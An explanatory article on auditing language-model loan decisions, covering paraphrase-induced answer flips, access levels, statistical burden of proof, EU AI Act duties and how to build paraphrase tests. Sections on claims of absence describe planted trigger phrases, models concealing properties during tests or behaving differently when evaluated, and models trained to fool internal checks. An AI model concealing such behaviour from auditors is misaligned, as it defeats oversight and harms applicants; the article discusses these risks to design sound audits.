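# Auditing neural-network decisions: inconsistent answers to rephrased questions and the limits of explanation in high-stakes certification

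## Why a trained network cannot be checked like ordinary software

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote, whereas a neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, read and produce text. Organisations use them for decisions in which a wrong answer can deny somebody a loan or a correct diagnosis, so someone has to judge whether the system is fit for the job. An *audit* is a systematic check, by someone other than the builder, of whether a stated claim about a system holds. *Certification* is a formal decision that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. Aviation authorities have certified software for more than thirty years, but the procedure suits neural networks badly. A network can answer a question correctly and then answer it wrongly when somebody rewords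 it, and nobody can find the reason by reading its numbers.

### One letter, two recommendations

A lender uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. (The lender and all figures for it are invented for illustration.) An applicant asks for $9,000 to buy a used car and writes, "I've been with the same firm six years and I've never missed a payment." The model recommends approval. In a copy of the letter, an auditor changes that sentence to, "I have worked for the same firm for six years and have never missed a payment." The applicant's income, debts and requested amount are unchanged, but the model now recommends refusal.

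The tidied letter is a *paraphrase*, a rewording that asks for exactly the same thing, so the correct answer cannot change. The changed recommendation is a *flip*, a change of answer between two inputs that should receive the same one. The auditor can know that one of the two recommendations is wrong without knowing whether this applicant deserves the loan. *Consistency*, giving the same answer across paraphrases or repeated runs, does not show that the answers are right, since a model that refused everybody would be perfectly consistent. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of bank complaints, therefore also includes edits that alter the facts, such as multiplying every dollar amount by ten, where the answer should be able to change.

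Real models do this too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) prints two versions of a request for $73,937 to pay for a vacation. The model rejected the casual version, calling the vacation a "significant red flag" in its written reasoning, but approved the formal version and rated the overall risk very low. The pair also shows how hard it is to change only the wording, because the formal letter mentions the applicant's family and the printed lines of the casual one do not. A second pair is more closely matched. Both versions request $3,064 for legal expenses and give the same income and the same credit score of 584, but one is in flawless English and the other is full of errors. Google's Gemma 3 12B noted the low score both times, yet approved one and rejected the other.

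The lender's instruction to the model is also part of the input, and its wording can vary just as the letter's can. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), which tested language models on loan approval, shows three wordings of one such instruction.

So the auditor has four questions:

1. How often does this happen?
2. Why does it happen?
3. The model wrote out a reason for its refusal. Can anyone trust it?
4. May the lender use the system?

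With ordinary software, a programmer would start with the second question, open the code and find the rule responsible. Much of the rest would follow from that. Whether this works for a trained network depends on how the network gets from the letter to the recommendation.

### From letter to recommendation

Software first splits the letter into *tokens*, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Each token corresponds to a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a dozen to more than a hundred layers. Every layer multiplies and adds them using *parameters* (or weights), numbers fixed by training, of which the network often has billions. A mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers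 from "bank" after "money". The numbers the network computes internally while processing one input are called *activations*.

The parameters stay the same for every applicant, but the activations change with every letter and every rewording. "I've" and "I have" are different tokens, so the activations for the two versions of the car letter differ from the first layer on. Nothing in the network's design forces them to converge by the last layer. If the model usually treats paraphrases alike, it learned to do so in training, and learned regularities of this kind can have exceptions.

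After the last layer the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Sampling* picks one, adds it to the text, and the process starts again. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the pick is: it raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the car letter leaves the lender's model with 0.55 on "approve" and 0.45 on "refuse". At temperature 1 the identical letter meets refusal in 45 runs out of 100, on average. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 0.60 to 0.40. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likelier token, so the letter gets approval every time, but a rewording that nudges 0.55 down to 0.48 now turns every approval into a refusal. An applicant at 0.98 would never notice a nudge of that size. (A model that writes out its reasoning first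 is messier, since one early word can steer everything after it.)

Even temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at that setting produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change a sum, and the server changed the order depending on how many other requests it was handling. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

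The *noise floor* is the amount of disagreement between a network's answers when the identical input is run again. If an auditor rewords a question and the answer flips once, the flip may be due to this noise rather than the rewording.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Deep learning models learn tasks from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the first and longest stage of training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, so a probability of 0.08 gives a penalty of about 2.5, and 0.16 gives about 1.8. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that a program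 can verify.

No one ever writes down how much debt is too much, or that "I've" and "I have" count as the same. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The lender can put a rule into its instruction, such as to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. But the rule enters the network as more tokens, alongside the letter, and nothing forces the output to follow it the way an "if" statement does in an ordinary program.

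### No specification to check against

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-178C, an aviation standard that shows checking against a specification at its strictest. For the most critical software, every requirement must be traceable to code and tests, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. A neural network cannot be checked this way because its training process and parameters would have to be traceable to requirements, and no requirement specifies either. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

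Ordinary software testing also measures coverage, for instance the share of a program's lines that the tests have run at least once. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds no meaningful equivalent for neural networks. Counting the share of parameters the tests use would fail because, in most designs, even a one-letter input uses nearly every parameter, so a single test would score close to 100%.

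The missing specification, though, is the most debatable difference between a trained network and ordinary software. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that real specifications are usually incomplete and sometimes wrong, and describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor whose requirement read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the catalyst valve had opened, and the reactor overheated. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), on automated driving, attributes much of the difficulty to an open and uncertain environment, which would make a complete specification impossible for any kind of system. Loan letters are also such an environment, so even a hand-written program for judging them would lack a complete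 specification.

A partial specification is still possible. For example, an auditor can require that the recommendation stay the same when the question is paraphrased, and can test this without first deciding which applicants deserve credit.

### No line at fault

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that caused 8.5 million Windows machines to fail. Shaw recounts that engineers identified the flaw and distributed a repair within hours, although many machines had to be restarted by hand and the disruption lasted for days. Engineers could locate the fault even though it was in a data file rather than in the code.

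The lender's auditor cannot trace a wrong recommendation to a faulty line of code, because the code that runs the network works as intended and carries out the same kind of multiplications whether the recommendation is right or wrong. With white-box access, meaning the right to inspect and alter parameters and activations, the auditor could record every number computed between the letter and the refusal, but the record would be hard to interpret. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that developers do not know with any precision why a usually accurate model sometimes errs.

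Only a few neurons (single units in a layer) stand for one concept, so there may be no single neuron for income or for missed payments. Most respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across several neurons.

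For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Suppose a city name produces the activations (1, 0), a date (−0.5, 0.87) and a piece of code (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions 120 degrees apart. When only a date is present, a reading along the date direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard by treating negative values as zero. When a date and a piece of code appear together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the reading for "date" falls from 1 to 0.5. The arrangement is therefore useful when concepts are rare enough that they seldom appear together and some interference is tolerable. However, the first neuron takes a non-zero value for all three concepts, so it has no single meaning.

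In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons in small artificial networks respond to a single concept while others respond to several. They expected to see the same mixture in real models but were much less sure that the exact geometry would carry over. The number of concepts makes real models hard to check in any case. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in one medium-sized model by looking at combinations of neurons, which isolate concepts better than single neurons do. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

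### No part to repair in isolation

Superposition also makes repair harder, since adjusting a neuron that serves four concepts can disturb all four. Retraining is even less precise. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies *negative flips*, cases where the old version of a model got an input right and the new version gets the same input wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of such cases divided by the number the old version got right. Suppose the lender's model judges 900 of 1,000 test letters correctly, and an update corrects 50 errors but introduces 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 3.3% of the applicants whom the old version judged correctly now get the wrong recommendation.

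Repairs to ordinary software can also cause problems. Shaw mentions measurement software whose downstream users had quietly compensated for a bug, so fixing it threw their results off. And narrow repairs to a network can leave its other behavior fairly intact. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) repaired models that write program code, one failed problem at a time, and measured the effect on 32 problems outside the repair. The side effects were mostly small, though every method that wrote directly into existing weights did its greatest damage on the small model. But 32 problems of the same kind cover very little of what else a model does. A programmer who changes one function can at least list the other functions that call it. There is no such list for a network, so the lender would have to test it broadly again after any repair.

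### Three meanings of "black box"

People who call such systems black boxes may mean that the vendor withholds access, that the workings are too complex to follow, or that the behaviour is unpredictable. These problems overlap less than they seem to. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a proprietary tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. The tool is secret, but its documentation suggests a model simple enough to understand. Conversely, a language model with downloadable parameters is open to everyone but too complex for anyone to follow. Once the engineers had fixed the order of addition, the Feynman prompt gave 1,000 identical texts, so the output became predictable even though the network was as complex as before.

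Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), whose subjects include loan qualification and credit scoring, also lists secrecy and complexity as sources of opacity, but its third source is technical illiteracy, which a lender can fix by hiring someone with the skills. Unpredictability is a better third item because it harms the applicant with the car letter and needs a different remedy. A contract or a law can end secrecy, while overcoming complexity requires research, which is slow. In the meantime, Amodei notes, a legal duty to explain mortgage decisions can prevent lenders from using opaque models for them at all.

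An auditor can measure unpredictability with only black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept such evidence for claims about bias or robustness, but deny that it can show a model has no hidden objectives. A claim about paraphrases is a claim about robustness, so the auditor can measure how often the lender's decisions flip when a letter is reworded, even before anyone understands why they flip. The result will hold only for letters like the ones tested.

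## Setting the claim, the access and the standard of proof

Before measuring anything, the auditor and the lender have to agree on a claim specific enough to test. They could test whether rewording changes the recommendation on at most 2% of letters, once they have settled which letters and which version of the model they mean, but "Is the model safe?" is too vague. (All figures for the lender remain illustrative.) The kind of claim determines what evidence the auditor needs and how much access to the model.

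### Four kinds of claim

The lender may claim that the model gets at least 90% of its recommendations right. To check this average, the auditor needs a random sample of real letters and a correct answer for each. Repayment records can provide answers only for approved applicants, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Loan officers can judge the letters instead, but then the claim is about agreement with loan officers, and the lender should word it that way.

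High average accuracy is weak evidence that a model's recommendations stay the same when letters are reworded. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the original letters and on 90% of their paraphrases. No recommendations flip if it fails on the same applicants both times, but 20% flip if it fails on entirely different applicants. The auditor therefore has to test stability separately, with pairs of letters. This test doesn't require knowing the correct recommendations, only agreement that both letters in a pair ask for the same thing.

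Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, express such a claim as a function g of the system f. The system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For the lender's limit on flips, g would be the flip rate minus 0.02. They write the principle that similar people should get similar treatment as D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L·d(x, x′), meaning that the difference between two outputs may be at most L times the difference between the two inputs. If paraphrases count as zero distance apart, every pair must produce identical outputs. A single flip refutes that claim, but no finite test can confirm it, because an untested pair may still flip. A sample can support a limit on the *rate* of flips over a defined set of letters. An auditor should therefore send back a claim such as "rewording never changes the outcome" and ask for a rate.

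The lender may also claim to know the reason for one decision, for example that high debts led to a particular applicant's refusal. A *faithful explanation* names what actually produced the output, not just a plausible reason. The auditor can check the lender's explanation with a *counterfactual test*, changing one thing in the input and measuring whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If debts were decisive, lowering them should turn the refusal into an approval, and tidying the grammar should not. Black-box access is enough for this test, but it shows only that the recommendation depends on the debts, not how the network gets from the debts to the recommendation.

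The hardest claim to establish is that something is absent. Suppose the lender wants assurance that nobody planted a secret phrase during training that wins approval for anyone who uses it. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word phrases, and trying them all at a thousand letters a second would take about 4,000 years.

### Why good behaviour does not prove absence

Seth and Sankarapu base their 2026 position paper on the difference between bounded claims and claims of absence. They accept behavioural tests for bounded claims, including the claim that a model has some capability, but not for claims of absence, because a model that hides a property during every test produces the same test results as a model that never had it.

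If a model with a hidden rule and a model without one are equally likely to pass a test, passing doesn't change the probability that the model has a hidden rule. An auditor who began with a 5% suspicion still has a 5% suspicion after a million clean answers. But this holds only if the concealment is perfect. A hidden rule that shows itself in one test out of 1,000 would almost certainly surface within 10,000 tests, so behavioural testing can still rule out concealment that fails that often. The secret phrase is closer to perfect concealment, since a model with a planted trigger behaves normally until someone happens to use it.

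Seth and Sankarapu apply the argument to law. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they compare the access required by the evidence it accepts with the access independent evaluators can routinely get. They call any shortfall in evaluators' access an *audit gap*. All seven instruments they examine most closely have one. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, comes closest to having none, largely because it tests bounded matters such as robustness against specified inputs.

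The ratings are less certain than the reasoning behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that their ratings of available access involve a judgement about what evaluators ought to be able to obtain. They recommend evidence from *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Both work at Lexsi Labs, which develops interpretability methods, so they have an interest in recommending this kind of evidence. They concede that the research is too immature to close the gap alone, and that a developer could train a model to look right on the internal checks. They propose a voluntary pilot. If it fails, they want governments to ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

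They also answer the objection that aviation and medicine manage with test results and structured safety arguments. They reply that failure modes in those fields are comparatively well known, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product will meet. Nothing similar limits what applicants may write to a loan model. But the lender can make a useful claim about flips without ruling out every hidden property, so the dispute hardly matters for that claim.

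### The case for testing outcomes

Cen and Alur think black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, mainly because other kinds of evidence don't determine how the trained model behaves. Models trained on the same data with the same procedure can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The network's design, without its parameters, determines even less. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows what happens in a collision without taking the engine apart.

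It is also practical, because an auditor can run thousands of letters through the model, reuse them when the vendor changes the network's design, and try situations that no applicant has yet presented. The vendor reveals no trade secrets. Cen and Alur point out that the equivalent test of a human hiring process would mean gathering everyone involved and giving them invented applications, and that the participants could misreport whom they would hire.

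But they go too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, because the vendor might give the auditor a different version from the one it sells, or the model might behave differently when it is being tested.

Some problems are also easier to find by reading a system's training objective than by testing its outputs. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. According to Cen and Alur, the company did not detect the problems until 2019, and the public learned of them only in 2021. An auditor with access to the objective could have asked about the weighting much earlier. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they recommend further access where those questions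 matter.

### What each level of access allows

With black-box access, the auditor can measure accuracy and flips and run counterfactual tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class some fairly generous arrangements as black-box, such as reading the model's unedited reasoning or switching off safety filters. They warn that there are too many possible inputs for sampling alone to cover, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors like the secret phrase.

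Documentation is a separate kind of access, which an auditor can have without seeing the model's parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls it "outside-the-box" access and includes training methods, code, data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. These help the auditor decide where to look. If the vendor trained the loan model mostly on letters in formal English, the auditor would write more of the paraphrases in casual English. But documents can be incomplete or wrong, and they describe the developer's work rather than the model's behavior.

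Partial access, often called grey-box access, usually starts with the probabilities behind each answer. With these, the auditor can read the car letter's 0.55 on "approve" from a single run, at least if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. Estimating that figure to within three percentage points from outputs alone would take about 1,050 runs at temperature 1. The auditor can also see near misses. A rewording that lowers "approve" from 0.98 to 0.60 doesn't change the answer at temperature 0, but it is a warning sign that a black-box test would miss. Charnock and colleagues also count reading some activations and retraining the model on custom data as grey-box access.

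With white-box access, the auditor can alter one part of the network to test whether it contributes to a refusal. How much this helps auditors in practice has to be tested by experiment. Both deeper levels of access carry risks for the vendor, since even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run certain internal tests while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

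Auditors also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with a few days can run existing tests but will struggle to design new ones. Because authors define the access levels differently, an audit report should list exactly what the auditor could see and do, instead of just saying "grey-box".

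### Who has to prove what

An audit also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. The auditor can presume either that the system complies or that it does not, and this choice can decide the outcome.

Suppose the lender's limit is a flip rate of 2%, and the auditor tests 200 letters with one paraphrase each, allowing a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning the presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, finding against the lender takes at least 8 flips, which a model with a true rate of 2% would produce just under 5% of the time. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the lender passes only with no flips, because a model at the limit would produce one or none about 9% of the time. A result from one to seven flips is too weak to overturn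 either presumption, so the outcome depends on which one the auditor started with.

The presumption also affects how much evidence the parties want to produce. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law on automated hiring tools, which they read as calling for statistically significant bias audits without specifying the presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the lender would want a bigger test, because with 2,000 letters it could have up to 29 flips and still pass. This seems the better presumption for credit decisions, because the lender is the one asking for permission and can most easily pay for more tests.

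The auditor also has to decide how much of the lender's or vendor's word to take on trust, which statistics cannot settle. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They designed the levels for audits of whole companies that build the most advanced models, and they describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

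| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some output scores, limited documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
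| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Collusion or compromised monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, including hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. Starting at AAL-2, they verify that the model they tested is the one in use. An audit of one lender's letter-reading model won't have a million-dollar budget, but its auditor faces the same problem of trust. The auditor could do a similar check by sending the same letters to the test system and the live system and comparing the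 answers. If the vendor doesn't allow that, the report should say that the auditor relied on the vendor's word that the two systems match.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the lender has customers in the EU and buys its system from a vendor, the vendor is the *provider* under the Act and the lender is the *deployer*.

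The provider must compile a technical file. Point 2(b) of Annex IV, in the European Commission's text, requires a description of the system's "general logic", the main design decisions and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters". For a scoring formula with twelve weights, the provider could describe each one. With billions of weights, it will probably describe the design in general terms, unless research on the network's internal mechanism produces something suitable for the file. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures, including technical ones that help deployers interpret outputs. Neither point includes a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Point 2(g) is more useful to an auditor because it covers test procedures, metrics for accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. A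 flip rate would fit there, though the text does not mention one.

Article 13, also in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer's instructions to state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people who oversee the system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article sets no standard for a correct interpretation, so a provider could satisfy it with a picture highlighting the words that supposedly mattered, even if the picture doesn't reflect how the system produced its output.

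Article 86, again in the European Commission's text, gives applicants a right of their own. It covers people who consider that a decision based on such a system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. They can demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender might say that the model recommended refusal, that an employee agreed, and that the main element was debt. Article 86 leaves open whether debt must actually have driven the model's output. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would be hard with a reason that merely sounds plausible. The right applies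 only where other EU law doesn't already grant it, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that it will have limited effect compared with the equivalent right in the EU's data protection law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk obligations because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone systems such as the loan model, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement covers the technical file and Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter and kept the general date of 2 August 2026. On paper, the lender must therefore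 give explanations 16 months before its vendor must give it the information to support them.

A lender could dispute this, arguing that it owes no explanation yet, at least under this Act. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are among the postponed provisions, which might support that argument. The amended Article 111 might also support it, because it exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the new date until their design changes significantly.

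The Act therefore makes all three kinds of demand, but not equally strongly. Its requirements for a documented process are the most detailed. The provider must declare a performance level, but the Act sets no fixed level that every system must reach. The deployer must explain individual decisions, with little guidance on what would make an explanation true.

### Banks, medical devices and aircraft

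Banking supervisors mostly focus on how banks manage their models. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which covers AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, arrange independent review and monitor the models in use. US regulators took a similar approach in 2011, when they called for "effective challenge" by people with the competence and independence to question a model, in guidance known as SR 11-7. Neither document sets an acceptable error rate. The requirement to explain decisions comes from a US credit law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons.

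Medical device regulation puts more emphasis on performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, which manufacturers support with test results. It sets no single accuracy figure for all devices and no general duty to explain each output. The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to an AI device, including how they will validate each change. If the agency authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission. The lender could similarly agree in advance which tests to repeat after a model update.

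Aviation comes closest to demanding all three. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed *learning assurance*, a documented process covering data, training and verification, to make up for the missing link between requirements and parameters. The guidance also calls for performance targets for the particular application and explanations that pilots or controllers can use in time to act. Under Regulation 2026/1744, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

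### Why the lender may not have the evidence

The employee who writes to a refused applicant probably has the letter, the recommendation and the model's written reason. The vendor has the training records and perhaps the parameters, but if it built its product on another company's general-purpose model, it may have only black-box access to the network. The employee therefore has to explain the decision while the vendor or the model's developer holds most of the evidence.

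The law gives the lender only some of this information. The Annex IV file is for authorities and certifiers, while the lender gets the instructions for use, which have to cover some items only "where applicable". A lender that builds its own system on a general-purpose model still has this problem, because it becomes the provider and has to document a network that somebody else trained.

Full access would not solve everything either, because even a network's developer usually cannot say why it produced a particular answer. The lender can therefore get only some of the missing evidence by negotiating its contract. It can ask the vendor for a fixed model version, output probabilities, notice of updates and permission for an auditor to run large numbers of tests. With these, it could check a stated reason by counterfactual test before sending it to the applicant. If the reason fails the test,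 the lender should have a person decide the case afresh and give the applicant that person's reasons.

### Three claims for the lender

The lender and the auditor fix the model version, the instruction and the temperature, and agree that the lender bears the burden of proof. They leave out any claim that the model has no hidden rules, since black-box access could not support it, and the report will state the omission. For applications under $20,000, sampled at random from the past year, the lender claims the following:

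1. **Accuracy.** The model's recommendation matches the joint judgement of two loan officers, who have not seen it, on at least 90% of applications.
2. **Stability.** The share of applications on which a paraphrase flips the recommendation exceeds the noise floor by at most 2 percentage points.
3. **Reasons.** When the model refuses an application and names one fact as decisive, changing that fact to a value that the lending policy accepts produces an approval at least 80% of the time. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the car, does so at most 2% of the time.

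## Building a test with rephrased questions

The lender's second claim allows rewording to flip the recommendation at most 2 percentage points more often than a rerun of the identical letter does. To test it, the auditor takes real applications, rewords them, runs every version through the model and counts the changed answers. The count depends heavily on how the auditor does each of these things. (All figures for the lender remain illustrative.)

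The method predates today's chatbots. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits Ribeiro and colleagues with formalising it in 2020 as *invariance tests*, which check that the output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used 328 paraphrases to show that the language models of the time often answered reworded factual questions inconsistently.

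### Choosing the applications

The claim calls for a random sample of applications. Picking difficult ones would produce more flips, but the rate would not apply to ordinary applicants. Choi (2025) deliberately chose difficult questions for *RoParQ*. A small Llama model answered three wordings of each multiple-choice question, with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if the model was right under every order for only one or two of the three wordings. Of 3,899 suitable questions from one source, 707 remained. Such a set is useful for comparing models or training them to be more consistent, but it will exaggerate how often a model flips in general. The lender's auditor can add a batch of borderline applications to look for failures, but should report those results separately.

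### Writing the paraphrases

Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote 15 questions by hand in nine styles, including polite, aggressive and jargon-heavy. Writing by hand gives the most control, but it is slow for hundreds of letters, so a language model usually writes most of the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a hint with each request, such as to reorder the clauses or sound casual. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used ten fixed kinds of rewrite for medical questions, such as replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They told the model to leave a question unchanged if it could not make the change safely. Labelling paraphrases by kind lets the auditor see later which kinds cause the flips. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension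 in LLMs*, translated questions through a series of very different languages and back into English. This varies the wording without anyone having to plan the changes, though the results may read like translations.

The test results depend partly on who writes the paraphrases. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, two models independently rewrote the same bank complaints, and one of the systems under test gave each version a probability of deserving compensation. Differences between the two writing models accounted for 47% of the variation in probability among versions of the same complaint. An auditor who uses a single model would partly be measuring that model's habits, so the lender's auditor should use at least two and have people write some of the paraphrases.

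The auditor also has to choose between natural rewordings, which resemble what applicants send, and adversarial ones, which come from searching for wordings that break the model. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) criticises existing paraphrase sets for aiming at accuracy and variety without targeting the patterns that expose fragile answers. An adversarial search finds weak spots faster, and the lender has a reason to want them found, since a broker who submits many applications could look for them too. But the failure rate from such a search depends on how hard somebody searched. The lender's claim is about a rate, so the main test needs natural wordings, and adversarial failures belong in a separate list.

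Paraphrases meant to be natural may still be unlike anything applicants write. The auditor can mix them with genuine letters and ask loan officers to pick out the fakes. If the officers do much better than chance, the flip rate measured on the paraphrases may not hold for real applicants.

Some paraphrases will be almost identical to the original. Faghih and colleagues divide the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text, and keep a paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8. Answers probably flip less often between near-copies, so including many of them would lower the flip rate without testing much. However, this rule would discard the two versions of the car letter, which overlap by about 0.97 if the letter has 150 words and only one sentence differs. Flips between near-copies are the hardest to defend, so the lender's auditor keeps some near-copies as a separate group.

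### Checking that the meaning is the same

If a paraphrase changes a fact, a different recommendation may be correct. This problem is common even in careful work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited 251 families of related questions that most people could solve, and dropped 115 for ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that altered the task.

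One quick way to check a paraphrase is to compare its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, with the original's and accept the paraphrase if the two are close enough. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. In a loan letter, the same could happen with "I have missed payments" and "I have never missed payments."

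An entailment model is better suited because it estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The auditor has to run it in both directions. If a paraphrase of the car letter leaves out the six years of employment, everything in the paraphrase still follows from the original, but the original no longer follows from the paraphrase, so only the second check detects the omission. Alkaeed and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.85 in both directions from at least two of three models. Faghih and colleagues accepted 0.75 from one model. A stricter threshold removes more bad paraphrases, but it may also remove good ones that are worded very differently from the original, which would make the test easier.

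The auditor can also ask a language model whether the two versions mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written the paraphrases. On a set of maths problems, human annotators accepted 92.4% of the pairs that this model accepted, and about 97.7% of the pairs that a second model accepted too.

The auditor can test whether such a judge notices changes at all by planting some. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, two outside models caught 99% and 98% of the edits meant to strengthen or weaken a complaint. But one flagged a material change in only 3.3% of the ordinary rewrites, and the other in 11.7%. They gave the same verdict 84.5% of the time, but two judges who rarely flag anything will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.16. Catching planted changes therefore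 doesn't show that a judge can recognise subtle ones.

People still have to check a sample. Alkaeed and colleagues started with 2,000 candidates, of which 1,776 passed the entailment check. Model judges rejected 23 of those, and a clinician reinstated 8, leaving 1,761. Because they had only one clinician, nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. At the lender, two loan officers could compare the amounts, dates, debts and degree of certainty in each pair.

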